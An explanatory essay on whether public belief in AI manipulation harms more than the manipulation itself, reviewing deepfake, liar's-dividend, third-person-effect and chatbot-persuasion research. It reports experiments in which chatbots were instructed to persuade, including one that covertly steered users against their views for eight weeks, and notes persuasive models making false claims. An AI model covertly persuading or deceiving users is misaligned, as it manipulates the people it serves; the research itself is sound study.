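# When belief in AI manipulation, rather than manipulation itself, is the main harm

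## What does it mean for belief in manipulation to be the harm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write persuasive text, imitate a person's voice and produce realistic video of events that never happened. People use them to deceive others, for example to sway voters, steal money, humiliate someone they know or mislead the public during a war. The obvious victims are those who believe the deception, but people also react to knowing or suspecting that it is happening. They may conclude that other voters have been fooled, or stop trusting genuine recordings, and someone with something to hide can exploit that distrust. In some cases these reactions may do more damage than the deception.

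A direct effect is a change in belief, attitude or behaviour that manipulative content causes in the people who encounter it. A perception effect is a change caused by what people believe about manipulation, such as how common or powerful they think it is, whether or not they have encountered any.

Suppose that just before a town elects its mayor, someone posts a fake audio clip of one candidate appearing to accept a bribe. A thousand people hear it before the platform takes it down, and 50 of them believe it and change their vote. Those 50 changed votes are direct effects. The local news then reports that an AI fake is circulating, and the report reaches 20,000 people who never heard the clip. If 400 of them decide that fakes settled the election and refuse to accept the result, those refusals are perception effects. The report affected a smaller share of its audience than the clip did (2%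 compared with 5%), but it affected more people because it reached 20 times as many.

The maker of the clip bears some responsibility for both outcomes, because the fake prompted the news report. The outcomes differ in how the harm reaches people. A false rumour about a clip that never existed could have produced the same 400 refusals. One person can also experience both effects. They might believe the clip on Monday, learn on Tuesday that it was fake, and dismiss a genuine recording the week after.

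The clip in this example is a deepfake, meaning audio, an image or video that someone has made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, a study of tweets about deepfakes in the Ukraine war, dates media attention to early 2018, when a Reddit community used AI to swap celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Competent deepfakes are now nearly indistinguishable from genuine recordings, as Cavedon-Taylor (2025) writes in *Deepfakes and Democracy*.

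Several technical tools can help people check content they can't judge by eye. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that documents its origin and edits. A watermark is a signal hidden in AI output that a matching tool can find later. Both help only if someone added them beforehand. An AI detector is software that can examine any file, but it only estimates, from the content alone, whether AI made it.

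### Three routes from belief to harm

People who think that manipulation has fooled others may lose faith in collective decisions. An election result has authority partly because it reflects what voters wanted. A person who thinks that fakes misled a large share of voters has a reason to see the result as the manipulators' choice, even if she fully trusts her own judgement and has no particular fake in mind. Her doubt rests on a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites a 2024 study of the United States by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch showing that the perception of widespread disinformation affects satisfaction with democracy.

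*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* models every substantively false or misleading claim as adding to the public's reasons for distrust. This is a reasonable starting point, but distrust does not have to track the amount of false content, because coverage of a single fake can reach far more people than the fake did, as it did in the invented town.

Believing in manipulation can also lead people to reject genuine content. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes a "dual threat": deepfakes offer a new way to spread falsehoods, and because they are hard to spot by eye, they threaten to make all video less informative. A viewer who cannot tell real from fake by looking must rely on other cues, such as the reputation of whoever posted the clip or how well it fits her existing views.

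In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2026) examined 106 well-liked comments on a post that shared a fake recording of General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the army's commander in Sudan's civil war. About 82% of the comments expressed distrust. Of the reasons Mohamed identified in these distrustful comments, 37% concerned the source of the post and only about 10% concerned the use of AI. Comments are an imperfect guide to what people believe, and some of these commenters accepted the recording but rejected the caption. Still, a person who rejects a fake because she dislikes the source will probably reject a genuine recording from that source too.

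Counting the fakes people catch therefore doesn't show whether they have become better at truth discrimination, the ability to tell true items from false ones. The count also depends on response bias, a general leaning towards answering "true" or "fake", whatever the item. Suppose a viewer watches ten real clips and ten fake ones, and calls five of each "fake". After a frightening news story, she repeats the exercise and calls eight of each "fake". Her truth discrimination is zero both times, and only her response bias has changed. She catches three more fakes, but she also rejects three more real clips and so no longer treats them as evidence.

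Finally, people caught on record can falsely call true, damaging evidence fake. The benefit they gain from doing so is called the liar's dividend. Writing about Sudan, Mohamed distinguishes this tactic from "perceived deepfakes", her term for cases in which members of the public reject genuine footage on their own. The difference matters because the person making a denial has an interest in the outcome and does not have to convince anyone that the recording is fake. Leaving some of the audience unsure may be enough.

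Although a false denial is itself a deception, its results are better counted as perception effects than as direct effects. The denial supplies no evidence of its own, and it is plausible because of what the audience already believes about fakes. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, suggest that a denial can work in two ways: it can create uncertainty about the facts, or it can give loyal supporters a reason to rally around a politician and against the politician's opponents. The reasoning above is weaker for support that comes from rallying, which may have little to do with fear of deepfakes. In their survey experiments, false claims of fakery raised support for politicians after written reports of a scandal, but were largely ineffective against video.

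Evidence for one of these routes should not be treated as evidence for another. The routes might reinforce each other, with each false denial making the public more suspicious of everything else. But Schiff and colleagues expected such denials to reduce trust in the media and generally found no such effect.

### Where the ideas come from

The idea that belief in persuasion has consequences of its own is much older than deepfakes. Its best-known statement is *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), in which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison proposed that most people expect a persuasive message in the mass media to influence others more than themselves. He added that a message sometimes leads to action because third parties expect it to influence its audience, whether or not it does.

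Davison traced his interest to a story he heard in 1949 or 1950. During the Second World War, Japanese forces dropped leaflets on Black American soldiers at Iwo Jima, saying that Japan had no quarrel with them and urging them to surrender or desert. Nothing indicated that the leaflets had any effect on the soldiers, yet commanders withdrew the unit the next day and then substantially reshuffled its officers. The story only establishes the order of events, so it cannot prove that the leaflets caused the withdrawal. If they did, this is a nearly pure perception effect, because the message failed to persuade its audience and the harm came from officers who feared that it would succeed.

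Davison's own tests were four informal surveys of 25 to 35 people each. He also drew on older polling, which the blog post *The Third Person Effect* quotes. In two American surveys from 1945, nearly four out of five respondents said that the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitudes towards Jews in the United States. In one of those surveys, over half still expected other people's attitudes to change.

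Those answers do not fit together well, but they don't show which one is wrong. Davison himself noted that people might overestimate a message's effect on others or underestimate its effect on themselves. *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?*, a later set of three studies, found evidence that people underestimate the effect on themselves. If so, a person who worries about gullible voters may be roughly right about them but wrong to think she is immune.

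Researchers have since split Davison's proposal into separate parts. Third-person perception is the tendency to judge that a message influences other people more than oneself. Presumed influence is the influence a person believes a message has on others, which can change that person's own attitudes and actions. The two are easy to confuse because researchers usually measure third-person perception by subtracting the influence people report on themselves from the influence they presume on others. *Another Point of View* (2023), a collection of responses to forty years of this research, opens by warning that this gap may not drive people to act, although it is well established and correlates with support for remedies such as censorship. Presumed influence on others could drive them by itself, or a general tendency to feel superior could explain both the gap and the wish to control what others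 see.

The term "liar's dividend" is more recent. Two legal scholars, Robert Chesney and Danielle Keats Citron, coined it in an article on the harms of deepfakes. They posted a draft in July 2018, when the technology was only beginning to spread, and the *California Law Review* published the article in 2019. Most of the harms in Chesney and Citron (2019), *Deep Fakes*, are direct. One example is a doctored image of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. The real picture showed González tearing up a shooting target, which the doctored version replaced with the US Constitution. Many people believed the fakes even though they were crude, the original was easy to find and journalists were paying attention.

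Chesney and Citron describe a harm they call "different in kind", in which deepfakes help a person escape the truth. The person can fake a recording that appears to contradict a true accusation, which is ordinary deception and works only if people believe the fake. The person can also denounce a genuine recording as a deepfake, which requires no fake. This second tactic is called the "liar's dividend". Chesney and Citron predicted that the dividend would grow "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, because a sceptical audience is readier to doubt real evidence.

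The claim that teaching people about manipulation helps liars was a prediction made without experimental evidence. The effect also depends on the teaching. If it only makes people more suspicious, it shifts their response bias and makes false denials easier, but if it improves truth discrimination, it should make false denials harder to sustain. Habgood-Coote (2023) disputes the gloomier forecasts in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, arguing that deepfakes are much less worrying once one recognises the role of social norms in how people learn from recordings, and that the history of photographic manipulation offers important precedents.

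### What it takes to call belief the main harm

Calling belief the main harm means claiming that it does more harm than the manipulation itself, which requires an estimate of both effects for the same case. Evidence that AI content persuades few people would not be enough, because the effects of the belief might be smaller still. Evidence that the public is worried would not be enough either. According to a 2019 survey that Schiff and colleagues cite, 90% of Americans say that altered videos and images cause confusion, but this figure doesn't measure what that belief leads people to do.

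A rough estimate of the harm from manipulation, or from belief in it, multiplies the number of people affected by the average change in each person and by the seriousness of that change. Seriousness is the hardest to estimate. In the invented town, 400 people rejected an election result and 50 people changed their vote, but the larger number isn't necessarily the greater harm. If the margin of victory was 30 votes, the changed votes may have put the wrong person in office. If the margin was 5,000, they didn't affect who won, and the rejections probably did more harm.

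The balance is also likely to differ by type of harm:

- **Elections** depend on public confidence as well as on votes, so the belief that fakes have misled others can do damage even when the fakes change few minds.
- **Fraud** is different, because a cloned voice that talks an employee into transferring money causes a direct and countable loss. Wariness has costs here too, such as ignored calls from a real bank, but it also protects people.
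- **Fake intimate images** can humiliate the person they depict even if every viewer knows that they are fake. Reducing public fear of deepfakes would do little for that person.
- **War footage** may be a stronger candidate for harm through belief. Mohamed found that AI-generated disinformation in Sudan remained limited while alleged deepfakes added to general uncertainty, although her close analysis of comments covers only a few posts and does not measure the harm on either side.

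Results from one of these areas may not carry over to another. *Real Fakes*, a philosophical article on online misinformation, points out that deepfakes of politicians committing gaffes do not undermine what a person can learn from videos of her friends. It leaves open exactly how far the loss of trust should extend, for example whether fakes of one politician should reduce trust in videos of all politicians. An estimate of total damage to "trust in video" would hide these differences.

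A perception effect can follow from a correct belief, even though the phrase "belief is the harm" can suggest that the belief is mistaken. Suppose viewers cannot tell real clips from fake ones, and three in ten clips of a certain kind are fake. A viewer who knows this should give each clip, real or fake, a 70% chance of being genuine. Real clips then lose some of their force as evidence, even though the viewer has made no error. Now suppose only one clip in fifty is fake, but the viewer still believes it is three in ten. She is 70% confident in each clip when she should be 98% confident, so overestimating the share of fakes accounts for 28 percentage points of lost confidence.

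A viewer who overestimates how common fakes are and one who estimates correctly have the same doubt, but they need different remedies. Accurate information about how rare fakes are would help the first viewer. The second already knows this, and needs either fewer fakes or a better way to recognise genuine recordings.

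## How much does AI manipulation change minds?

Whether belief in manipulation is the larger harm depends partly on how much the manipulation itself changes minds. That depends on how many people see the content, how much it changes each person's views, how much of the change lasts until it matters, and what they would have seen otherwise. Most experiments measure only how much the content changes each person's views.

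Suppose a campaign in an electorate of one million uses a chatbot to talk to 20,000 voters, and 2,000 of them switch sides. If 30% of the switchers still hold their new view on polling day, the campaign gains 600 votes. If it had spent the same money on phone calls, it might have gained 250, so using AI added 350. A researcher who tested the chatbot on volunteers would correctly report that one conversation in ten changes a vote, but across the whole electorate AI changed about one vote in 2,900.

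### What one message or conversation does

*Confronting Misinformation Produced by Generative AI*, a report by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a consortium of more than 500 researchers, pools experiments on false content made with AI. It covers 60 effect estimates from 24 publications and 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. Participants in more recent studies found AI-generated text more accurate and credible than participants in older studies did, but they were more sceptical of images and video. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), two of the panel's scientists, conclude in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that text is now the more immediate and persuasive risk.

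That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data support. The trend comes from comparing studies that used different fakes, so some of it may be due to the choice of fakes. The studies also mostly measured whether people found an item credible, not whether it changed their opinion or vote. And if the growing scepticism is partly response bias, people also doubt genuine video more, which increases the perception effect even as it reduces the direct one.

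The best evidence on changes of opinion comes from conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. People who talked to the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ended up 11.8 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation, compared with 10.5 points for the larger GPT-4.5. A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

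In the experiments, tailoring arguments to each person added only about 0.4 points on average, which gives little support to the fear that AI persuades through personalisation. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

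Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The chatbot trials mix the two, because the models argued with both true and false claims. The results therefore measure how much conversation with an AI can change minds, and only part of that change comes directly from manipulation.

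*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared AI with ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Each persuader's effect below is the shift in opinion relative to a chat on a non-political subject.

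| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead seems to come from how fast it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Slowing it down also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the conditions the number of claims was closely correlated with how far people's views moved. Whether the claims were true made little difference. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants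 felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), so participants had little chance of protecting themselves from false claims.

The table also gives a rough estimate of how much AI adds to what a campaign would otherwise do. Using AI gains about 13 points per conversation if the campaign would otherwise have said nothing, but only about 6 if it would have used a professional canvasser. If the other side uses AI on the same voters, the net gain could be smaller still.

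AI could also move people to act. In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence, even though the fundraisers' firm had collected for that charity for seven years.

### How long the change lasts

Much of the effect fades. One month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. In the 2026 follow-up, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again between five and ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. AI's effect on donations had also disappeared when participants faced a new decision roughly four and a half months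 later.

How much protection this gives depends on timing. If one voter in a hundred had such a conversation in the last week of a campaign, average agreement across the electorate would be about 0.13 points higher on polling day. If those conversations took place the previous winter, the increase would be about 0.02 points. A campaign can repeat its message and deliver it close to the vote, but it is harder to produce lasting changes in a society's beliefs with a single conversation.

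Even so, the effect fades more slowly than a sceptic might expect. It was still detectable after several months, which is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. The share that remained was at least as large for AI as for the human persuaders.

### How often people meet persuasive AI

The participants in these trials had agreed to discuss politics with a stranger for money. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when nobody sets the topic. The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided the users into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment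 to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.49 points. In standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers typically vary, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36. When the researchers treated one question as a yes-or-no ballot, the stealth chatbot shifted about 1% of votes, an estimate compatible with no effect, and the open conversation shifted 21%.

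Some of this difference arose because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks it had raised the subject with a third of its targets, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economics news story to the home page for all groups. By the end it had never raised the subject with 40% of its targets. The researchers had picked basic income because it connects to jobs and money, which come up fairly often. Abortion, by comparison, came up in 0.04% of conversations.

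But rarity can't explain the whole gap. Among people who encountered the arguments because of the modified chatbot, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings encountered its arguments more than twice as often, but their views shifted no more. Passing mentions exposed people to less persuasion. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey, since it was larger among people who had an opening for the topic in the preceding 24 hours, although the researchers warn against reading that comparison as causal.

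A company that wanted a larger effect would have to push harder. Even with this restrained version, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

The experiment could overstate or understate how much chatbots change minds. Velez and colleagues paid people to chat and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, which should have made persuasion easier. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a developer could train a model to persuade, or steer it across many topics for years. The participants also knew that they were in a study. The experiment does show that multiplying the effect of a paid conversation by the number of people who use chatbots would overstate the total effect, because most of those people never have that conversation.

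### Fakes that do harm even when viewers see through them

Chatbot trials ask whether people adopt a view. A fake video of a politician can do damage even if nobody accepts what it shows.

Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran a week-long experiment in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, published in *Communication Research* in 2026. Some participants watched a genuine political address and others watched a deepfake. In the American deepfake, Representative Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who had stormed the US Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to give an extreme speech against immigration. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that viewers found the fakes much less believable than the genuine videos but still thought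 worse of both politicians afterwards. The politicians' own supporters turned against them most. The Pelosi deepfake did not make viewers more sympathetic to the riot.

*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) found a similar pattern among 802 Austrians. In the study's deepfake, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Christian refugees were particularly welcome. People who saw it rated it about one point less credible on a seven-point scale than others rated the authentic clip. Yet they also rated her integrity lower and were more likely to think that she favoured Christian refugees. Both differences were 0.30 standard deviations. How credible people found the video did not explain their false belief. One possible reason is that people remember a claim but forget where they encountered it, so their judgement of the source no longer protects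 them.

Even an explicit warning may do little to reduce a deepfake's influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, ran three experiments at the University of Bristol with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Each participant watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or a moral wrong, and some first read a warning that the video was fake. Most people still relied on the video when they answered questions about the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky add that the task may have contributed, since someone who is asked about guilt after watching a confession may assume that the question is about the video. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* similarly reports that, in two experiments with 1,223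 participants, a misleading AI-written article swayed readers' reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it.

These results count against the claim that belief in manipulation is the main harm. If watching a fake changes someone's opinion, that is a direct effect even if she wasn't fooled, so counting only people who were fooled understates the total. In the invented town from the previous section, 50 of the thousand people who heard the fake clip believed it and changed their vote. If one in fifty of the other 950 didn't believe the clip but came to dislike the candidate enough to switch anyway, that would add 19 votes and raise the direct effect by more than a third.

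The damage may not last, though. In the Hameleers experiment, it had largely faded by the end of the week. A fake released in the last days before a vote could still matter, but the experiment gives no reason to expect permanent harm from one viewing. The videos had visible glitches and made outlandish claims, so better fakes could fool more people. The experiment doesn't show whether that added damage would fade as quickly.

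Researchers disagree about whether a correction repairs the harm. Fact-checks in the Hameleers experiment made people believe the videos even less but did not improve the politicians' reputations. But Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested 2,085 people and found that a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage from a fake scandal and sometimes removed it. Dan's politician was fictitious, according to Weikmann and colleagues, so the fake was participants' only reason to think badly of the politician. That might make a correction more effective than it would be for Pelosi, about whom Americans already had strong feelings.

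Dan's results also complicate the IPIE's ranking of text above images. Her fake videos harmed the politician, while text-only versions of the scandals did not. People may find false text more credible but still react more strongly to seeing someone appear to disgrace himself. Text seems more likely to give people false beliefs about facts, while video seems more likely to damage a particular person's reputation.

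### Are the fears overblown?

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier have argued that alarm about AI misinformation is overblown. People fear that AI will produce more false content, make it more convincing, and tailor it to each reader. The personalisation results above give the sceptics some support on tailoring. Whether the other two fears are justified depends on what people would have seen without AI.

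More content does not necessarily mean more exposure, because people have limited attention. In 2024, Government Technology reported research by Valerie Wirtschafter in which AI-generated media made up only 1% of the posts that X users had flagged as misleading since ChatGPT's launch. *What's the harm?* (2026), a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, says that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity examines. It also describes a study of 112 such items that people had seen tens of millions of times. The two shares don't measure growth, because one covers posts flagged by users and the other covers claims that fact-checkers chose to investigate. Still, the argument that AI fakes are too rare to matter is weaker now than it was in 2024.

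Sceptics point out that a liar without AI can use ordinary editing software or a misleading caption, so the higher quality of AI fakes matters little if cruder ones do the same harm. Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists, examined 78 political deepfakes from the 2024 elections and concluded that the threat was overhyped, because fakes made without AI were more common and worked about as well. In experiments, Weikmann and colleagues found that a crudely edited video misled people about von der Leyen at least as much as a deepfake did, and Dan found that the editing technique made no difference to the damage.

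Some readers objected that Kapoor and Narayanan could count only the fakes that somebody had identified. That is a fair criticism of any claim about how many fakes there are, but it does less to weaken the comparison between techniques. A stronger objection is that the argument that cheap tools can substitute for AI works for videos but not for conversations. Editing software can replace a deepfake tool, but there is no cheap replacement for a debater who is available to millions of people at once, and the 2026 experiments show that AI already outperforms human debaters. The remaining obstacle is getting people to talk to AI about politics.

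Sceptics can also point to the 2024 elections. Researchers who followed them found no conclusive evidence that AI content had changed the outcome of a major one, as Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* reported, even though IPIE (2025) found that campaigns' use of AI was widespread around the world. But election results are a poor measure of persuasion. A shift of half a percentage point would decide only a few contests and go unnoticed in the rest, and researchers cannot observe how the same election would have gone without the fakes.

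The US midterms of November 2026 were a harder test, because spending on AI-made ads rose steeply. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalled a month before the vote that experts had already expected 2024 to be the "first AI election". The new spending weakens the claim that campaigns have little use for AI, but it does not show that the ads changed many votes. Money buys exposure, which is only one of the four quantities, and an ad made with AI need not deceive anyone. Its effect should be compared with that of the ad the same campaign would have run otherwise. If AI only replaced a film crew, its direct effect on voters could be close to zero. If it let a campaign show an opponent saying things they never said, the deepfake experiments suggest some damage even among viewers who recognised the trick. Political ads in general have a small effect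 on how people see a candidate, about the same size as the stealth chatbot's.

Chatbots probably had few opportunities to change minds in that election. In the last week of September, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and users asked how they should vote in about 0.01%, according to company figures that Velez and colleagues cite. So many people use chatbots that even a small share can mean many conversations. But the people who start these conversations are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their minds are usually the hardest to change.

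Part of the disagreement is about the future. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch agrees with the sceptics that AI's advantage probably does not yet extend outside the lab, but warns that persuasion is harder to measure than skill in mathematics or hacking. In a later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon be much more persuasive than the best human persuaders. Today's modest effects are weak evidence against that forecast, though they are good evidence about AI's current influence. At present, AI's direct effect on political opinion appears to be substantial among people who engage with it and small across the population. The effects of believing in AI manipulation could therefore be larger in politics, but this evidence does not show that they are.

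### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

The same four quantities lead to a different conclusion for fraud. Suppose criminals clone the voices of people's relatives and make 10,000 calls asking for emergency money. If 20 people each send $5,000, the calls have worked only 0.2% of the time, but the victims have lost $100,000. A success rate that low would be hard to detect in a persuasion trial. The effect also doesn't have to last. Even if a victim realises an hour later that the voice was fake, the money may already be gone. Some of these people might have fallen for an old-fashioned phone scam, so only the extra losses can be attributed to AI. Even so, public worry about voice cloning would have to do a lot of harm to outweigh those losses.

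Reach also matters less for sexual deepfakes, which can humiliate a person without fooling anyone. An image that circulates in one school can seriously harm the pupil it depicts, and it can resurface years later, so the harm may not fade as researchers found that changes in political attitudes do. Here the direct harm is clearly greater than the harm from belief in AI manipulation, and a finding that AI rarely changes votes has no bearing on it.

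## Do people overestimate how much others are swayed?

If AI's direct effect on political opinion is small across the population, some of the public's fear of it could be mistaken. Surveys show very consistently that people expect a message to influence others more than themselves, but few researchers have directly tested whether people overestimate the influence on others.

### A large and reliable gap

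In a typical study of third-person perception, participants rate how much a message would influence them and how much it would influence other people, often on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The gap is the difference between the two ratings.

An early meta-analysis combined 121 estimates of this gap from 32 studies. The average was r = 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no difference between the ratings and 1 means the strongest possible difference. Social scientists usually call 0.5 a large effect. Some of the studies were unpublished, so journals' preference for positive results is less likely to explain the gap. The gap was larger among college students and in non-random samples. Students may think they are smarter than other people, and if so, researchers' habit of recruiting them has inflated the average.

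In a 2008 meta-analysis, Sun, Pan and Shen found that the gap between how much people think a message influences others and how much they think it influences them was best predicted by how desirable it would be to be influenced. People are reluctant to admit that a smear swayed them, but some are happy to say that a good cause did. The psychologists Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton, in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?*, cite research on AIDS-prevention adverts in which some participants reported more influence on themselves than on others. Few people would want to admit that a deepfake had swayed them, so the gap for deepfakes would probably be wide whether or not people exaggerate the power of deepfakes.

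### Why a gap is not an error

As Davison noted, a gap between people's estimates of the influence on themselves and on others can mean that they overestimate the influence on others or underestimate the influence on themselves. Both estimates can also be right. Suppose a fake video lowers the average viewer's opinion of a politician by 4 points on a 100-point scale. Anna says it moved her by 1 point and other people by 4. Ben says it moved him by 4 points and other people by 7. Both report a gap of 3 points. If the video actually moved each of them by 4 points, Anna underestimates its effect on herself, while Ben overestimates its effect on others. Carla gives the same answers as Anna, but she knows the politician's record well and the video did move her by only 1 point, so both her answers are correct. Only Ben exaggerates the threat to an election, and researchers cannot identify him from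 a survey that records only the gap.

It is possible for most people to be less gullible than average. If nine people in ten believe one fake a year and the tenth believes 11, the average is two, and nine of the ten are below it.

In *Why we should rethink the third-person effect*, Lyons (2022) tested how often people are right when they say they are less susceptible to false news than others. He used three nationally representative surveys of 10,004 Americans in total, which included behavioural measures of susceptibility. Among those who thought themselves less susceptible than others, between 62% and 68% really were less susceptible than average. These beliefs therefore partly reflect real differences between people, although about a third of those who held them were wrong.

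The University of Utah describes research in which Lyons asked people to judge the accuracy of Facebook headlines and rate their own ability to tell legitimate ones from false ones. About 90% rated themselves above average. Three in four overestimated their ability, and respondents on average placed themselves 22 percentiles too high. Someone at the 60th percentile who places herself at the 82nd is right that she is better at this than most people, but she is easier to fool than she thinks.

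Neither result shows, in absolute terms, how much people think false news influences others. A person could correctly believe she is harder to fool than average and still think a story has fooled half the country when it has fooled a tenth.

### Comparing perceived change with actual change

To find where the error lies, researchers have to measure how far attitudes actually moved and ask people to estimate that movement in the same units. Douglas and Sutton did this in three studies published in 2004.

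In Study 1, 80 psychology students in New Zealand rated their agreement with six statements about gun control on a scale from 1 to 7. They also guessed how their classmates would answer. A week later, 65 of them read a text from an American website that argued against gun control. They then responded to the same statements four times, giving:

- their own current view
- the view they remembered holding before they read the text
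- what they thought their classmates' current view was
- what they thought their classmates' view had been before the text.

The actual change is the difference between a student's answers in week one and week two. The change students saw in themselves is the difference between their current view and the one they remembered. The change they attributed to others is the difference between the two guesses they made about classmates in week two. Because the classmates were the other participants, these guesses can be checked against the actual change across the class.

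The text moved students 0.45 points towards the pro-gun side. They thought it had moved them by only 0.07 points and their classmates by 0.33. Their estimate for classmates did not differ significantly from the actual change, but their estimate for themselves was far too low, mostly because they misremembered their earlier opinions. Their average rating was 2.67 in the first week and 3.11 after the text, but they remembered having started at 3.04.

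Some students may have taken "before reading the material" to mean a few minutes earlier, not the week before. So for Studies 2 and 3, Douglas and Sutton measured actual change by comparing readers with a control group that had read nothing. *The hidden impact of conspiracy theories* (Douglas and Sutton, 2008) used the same method with 96 British students, half of whom read claims that Princess Diana's death was no accident. All the figures below are points on seven-point scales.

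| Message | Actual change | Change people saw in themselves | Change they attributed to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against gun control | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| In defence of fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Against fossil fuels | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Conspiracy theories about Diana | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

People underestimated their own change every time, and on average they noticed less than a third of it. Their estimates of how much others changed were too low in two cases and too high in two, and never differed reliably from the actual change. On this evidence, third-person perception comes mainly from people failing to notice how much they themselves were persuaded.

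There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this finding. Only about 40 to 65 people read each message, so the studies could have missed a moderate overestimate. In the study of the text against fossil fuels, for example, the estimate for others was 23% too high, but the difference was not statistically significant. The "others" were also fellow students or, in Study 3, students' friends and family. People can probably judge how their classmates react better than how voters across a country do.

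The accuracy in Study 1 also depends on which guesses one compares. In the first week, students placed their classmates at 3.75 on the pro-gun scale. In the second week, they placed them at 3.79 but said the classmates had been at 3.46 before the text, a change of 0.33. The guesses students made in each week about their classmates' current views differed by only 0.04. Most of the 0.33 appeared because students lowered their estimate of where their classmates had started. They may have assumed the text must have worked on other people and adjusted the starting point to fit.

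Douglas and Sutton also asked the usual direct question about how much the message would influence each group. The gap on that question should have been related to the gap in perceived attitude change, but the correlation was close to zero in two of the three studies and 0.40 in the other. The direct question may therefore be a poor measure of how much attitude change people expect, even though most of the research relies on it. Some scholars in *Another Point of View* go further and discuss whether the third-person effect is real.

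Earlier attempts to check people's accuracy had reached conflicting results. Gunther (1991) gave participants an unfavourable newspaper article about an American police chief. He measured its actual effect by comparing readers with non-readers on a 19-point scale of approval. He then asked participants how much the article had changed their own and others' opinions, using a different 19-point scale with "no change" in the middle. Their ratings for themselves were closer to the actual effect than their ratings for others, which suggests that they overestimated the effect on others. Gunther and Thorson (1992) found the same in a study of commercials. But Cohen and colleagues (1988), who used a similar method with defamatory messages, found that ratings for others were more accurate.

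Douglas and Sutton object that the two scales measure different things. A reader who answers "+2" when asked how much an article changed her opinion has not necessarily moved two points on a scale of approval, so subtracting one number from the other gives a result with no clear meaning. The objection is good, but it undermines the two results that conflict with Douglas and Sutton's no more than it undermines Cohen and colleagues' result, which agrees with theirs. That leaves four small experiments with a sound method, all done by the same two psychologists long before deepfakes.

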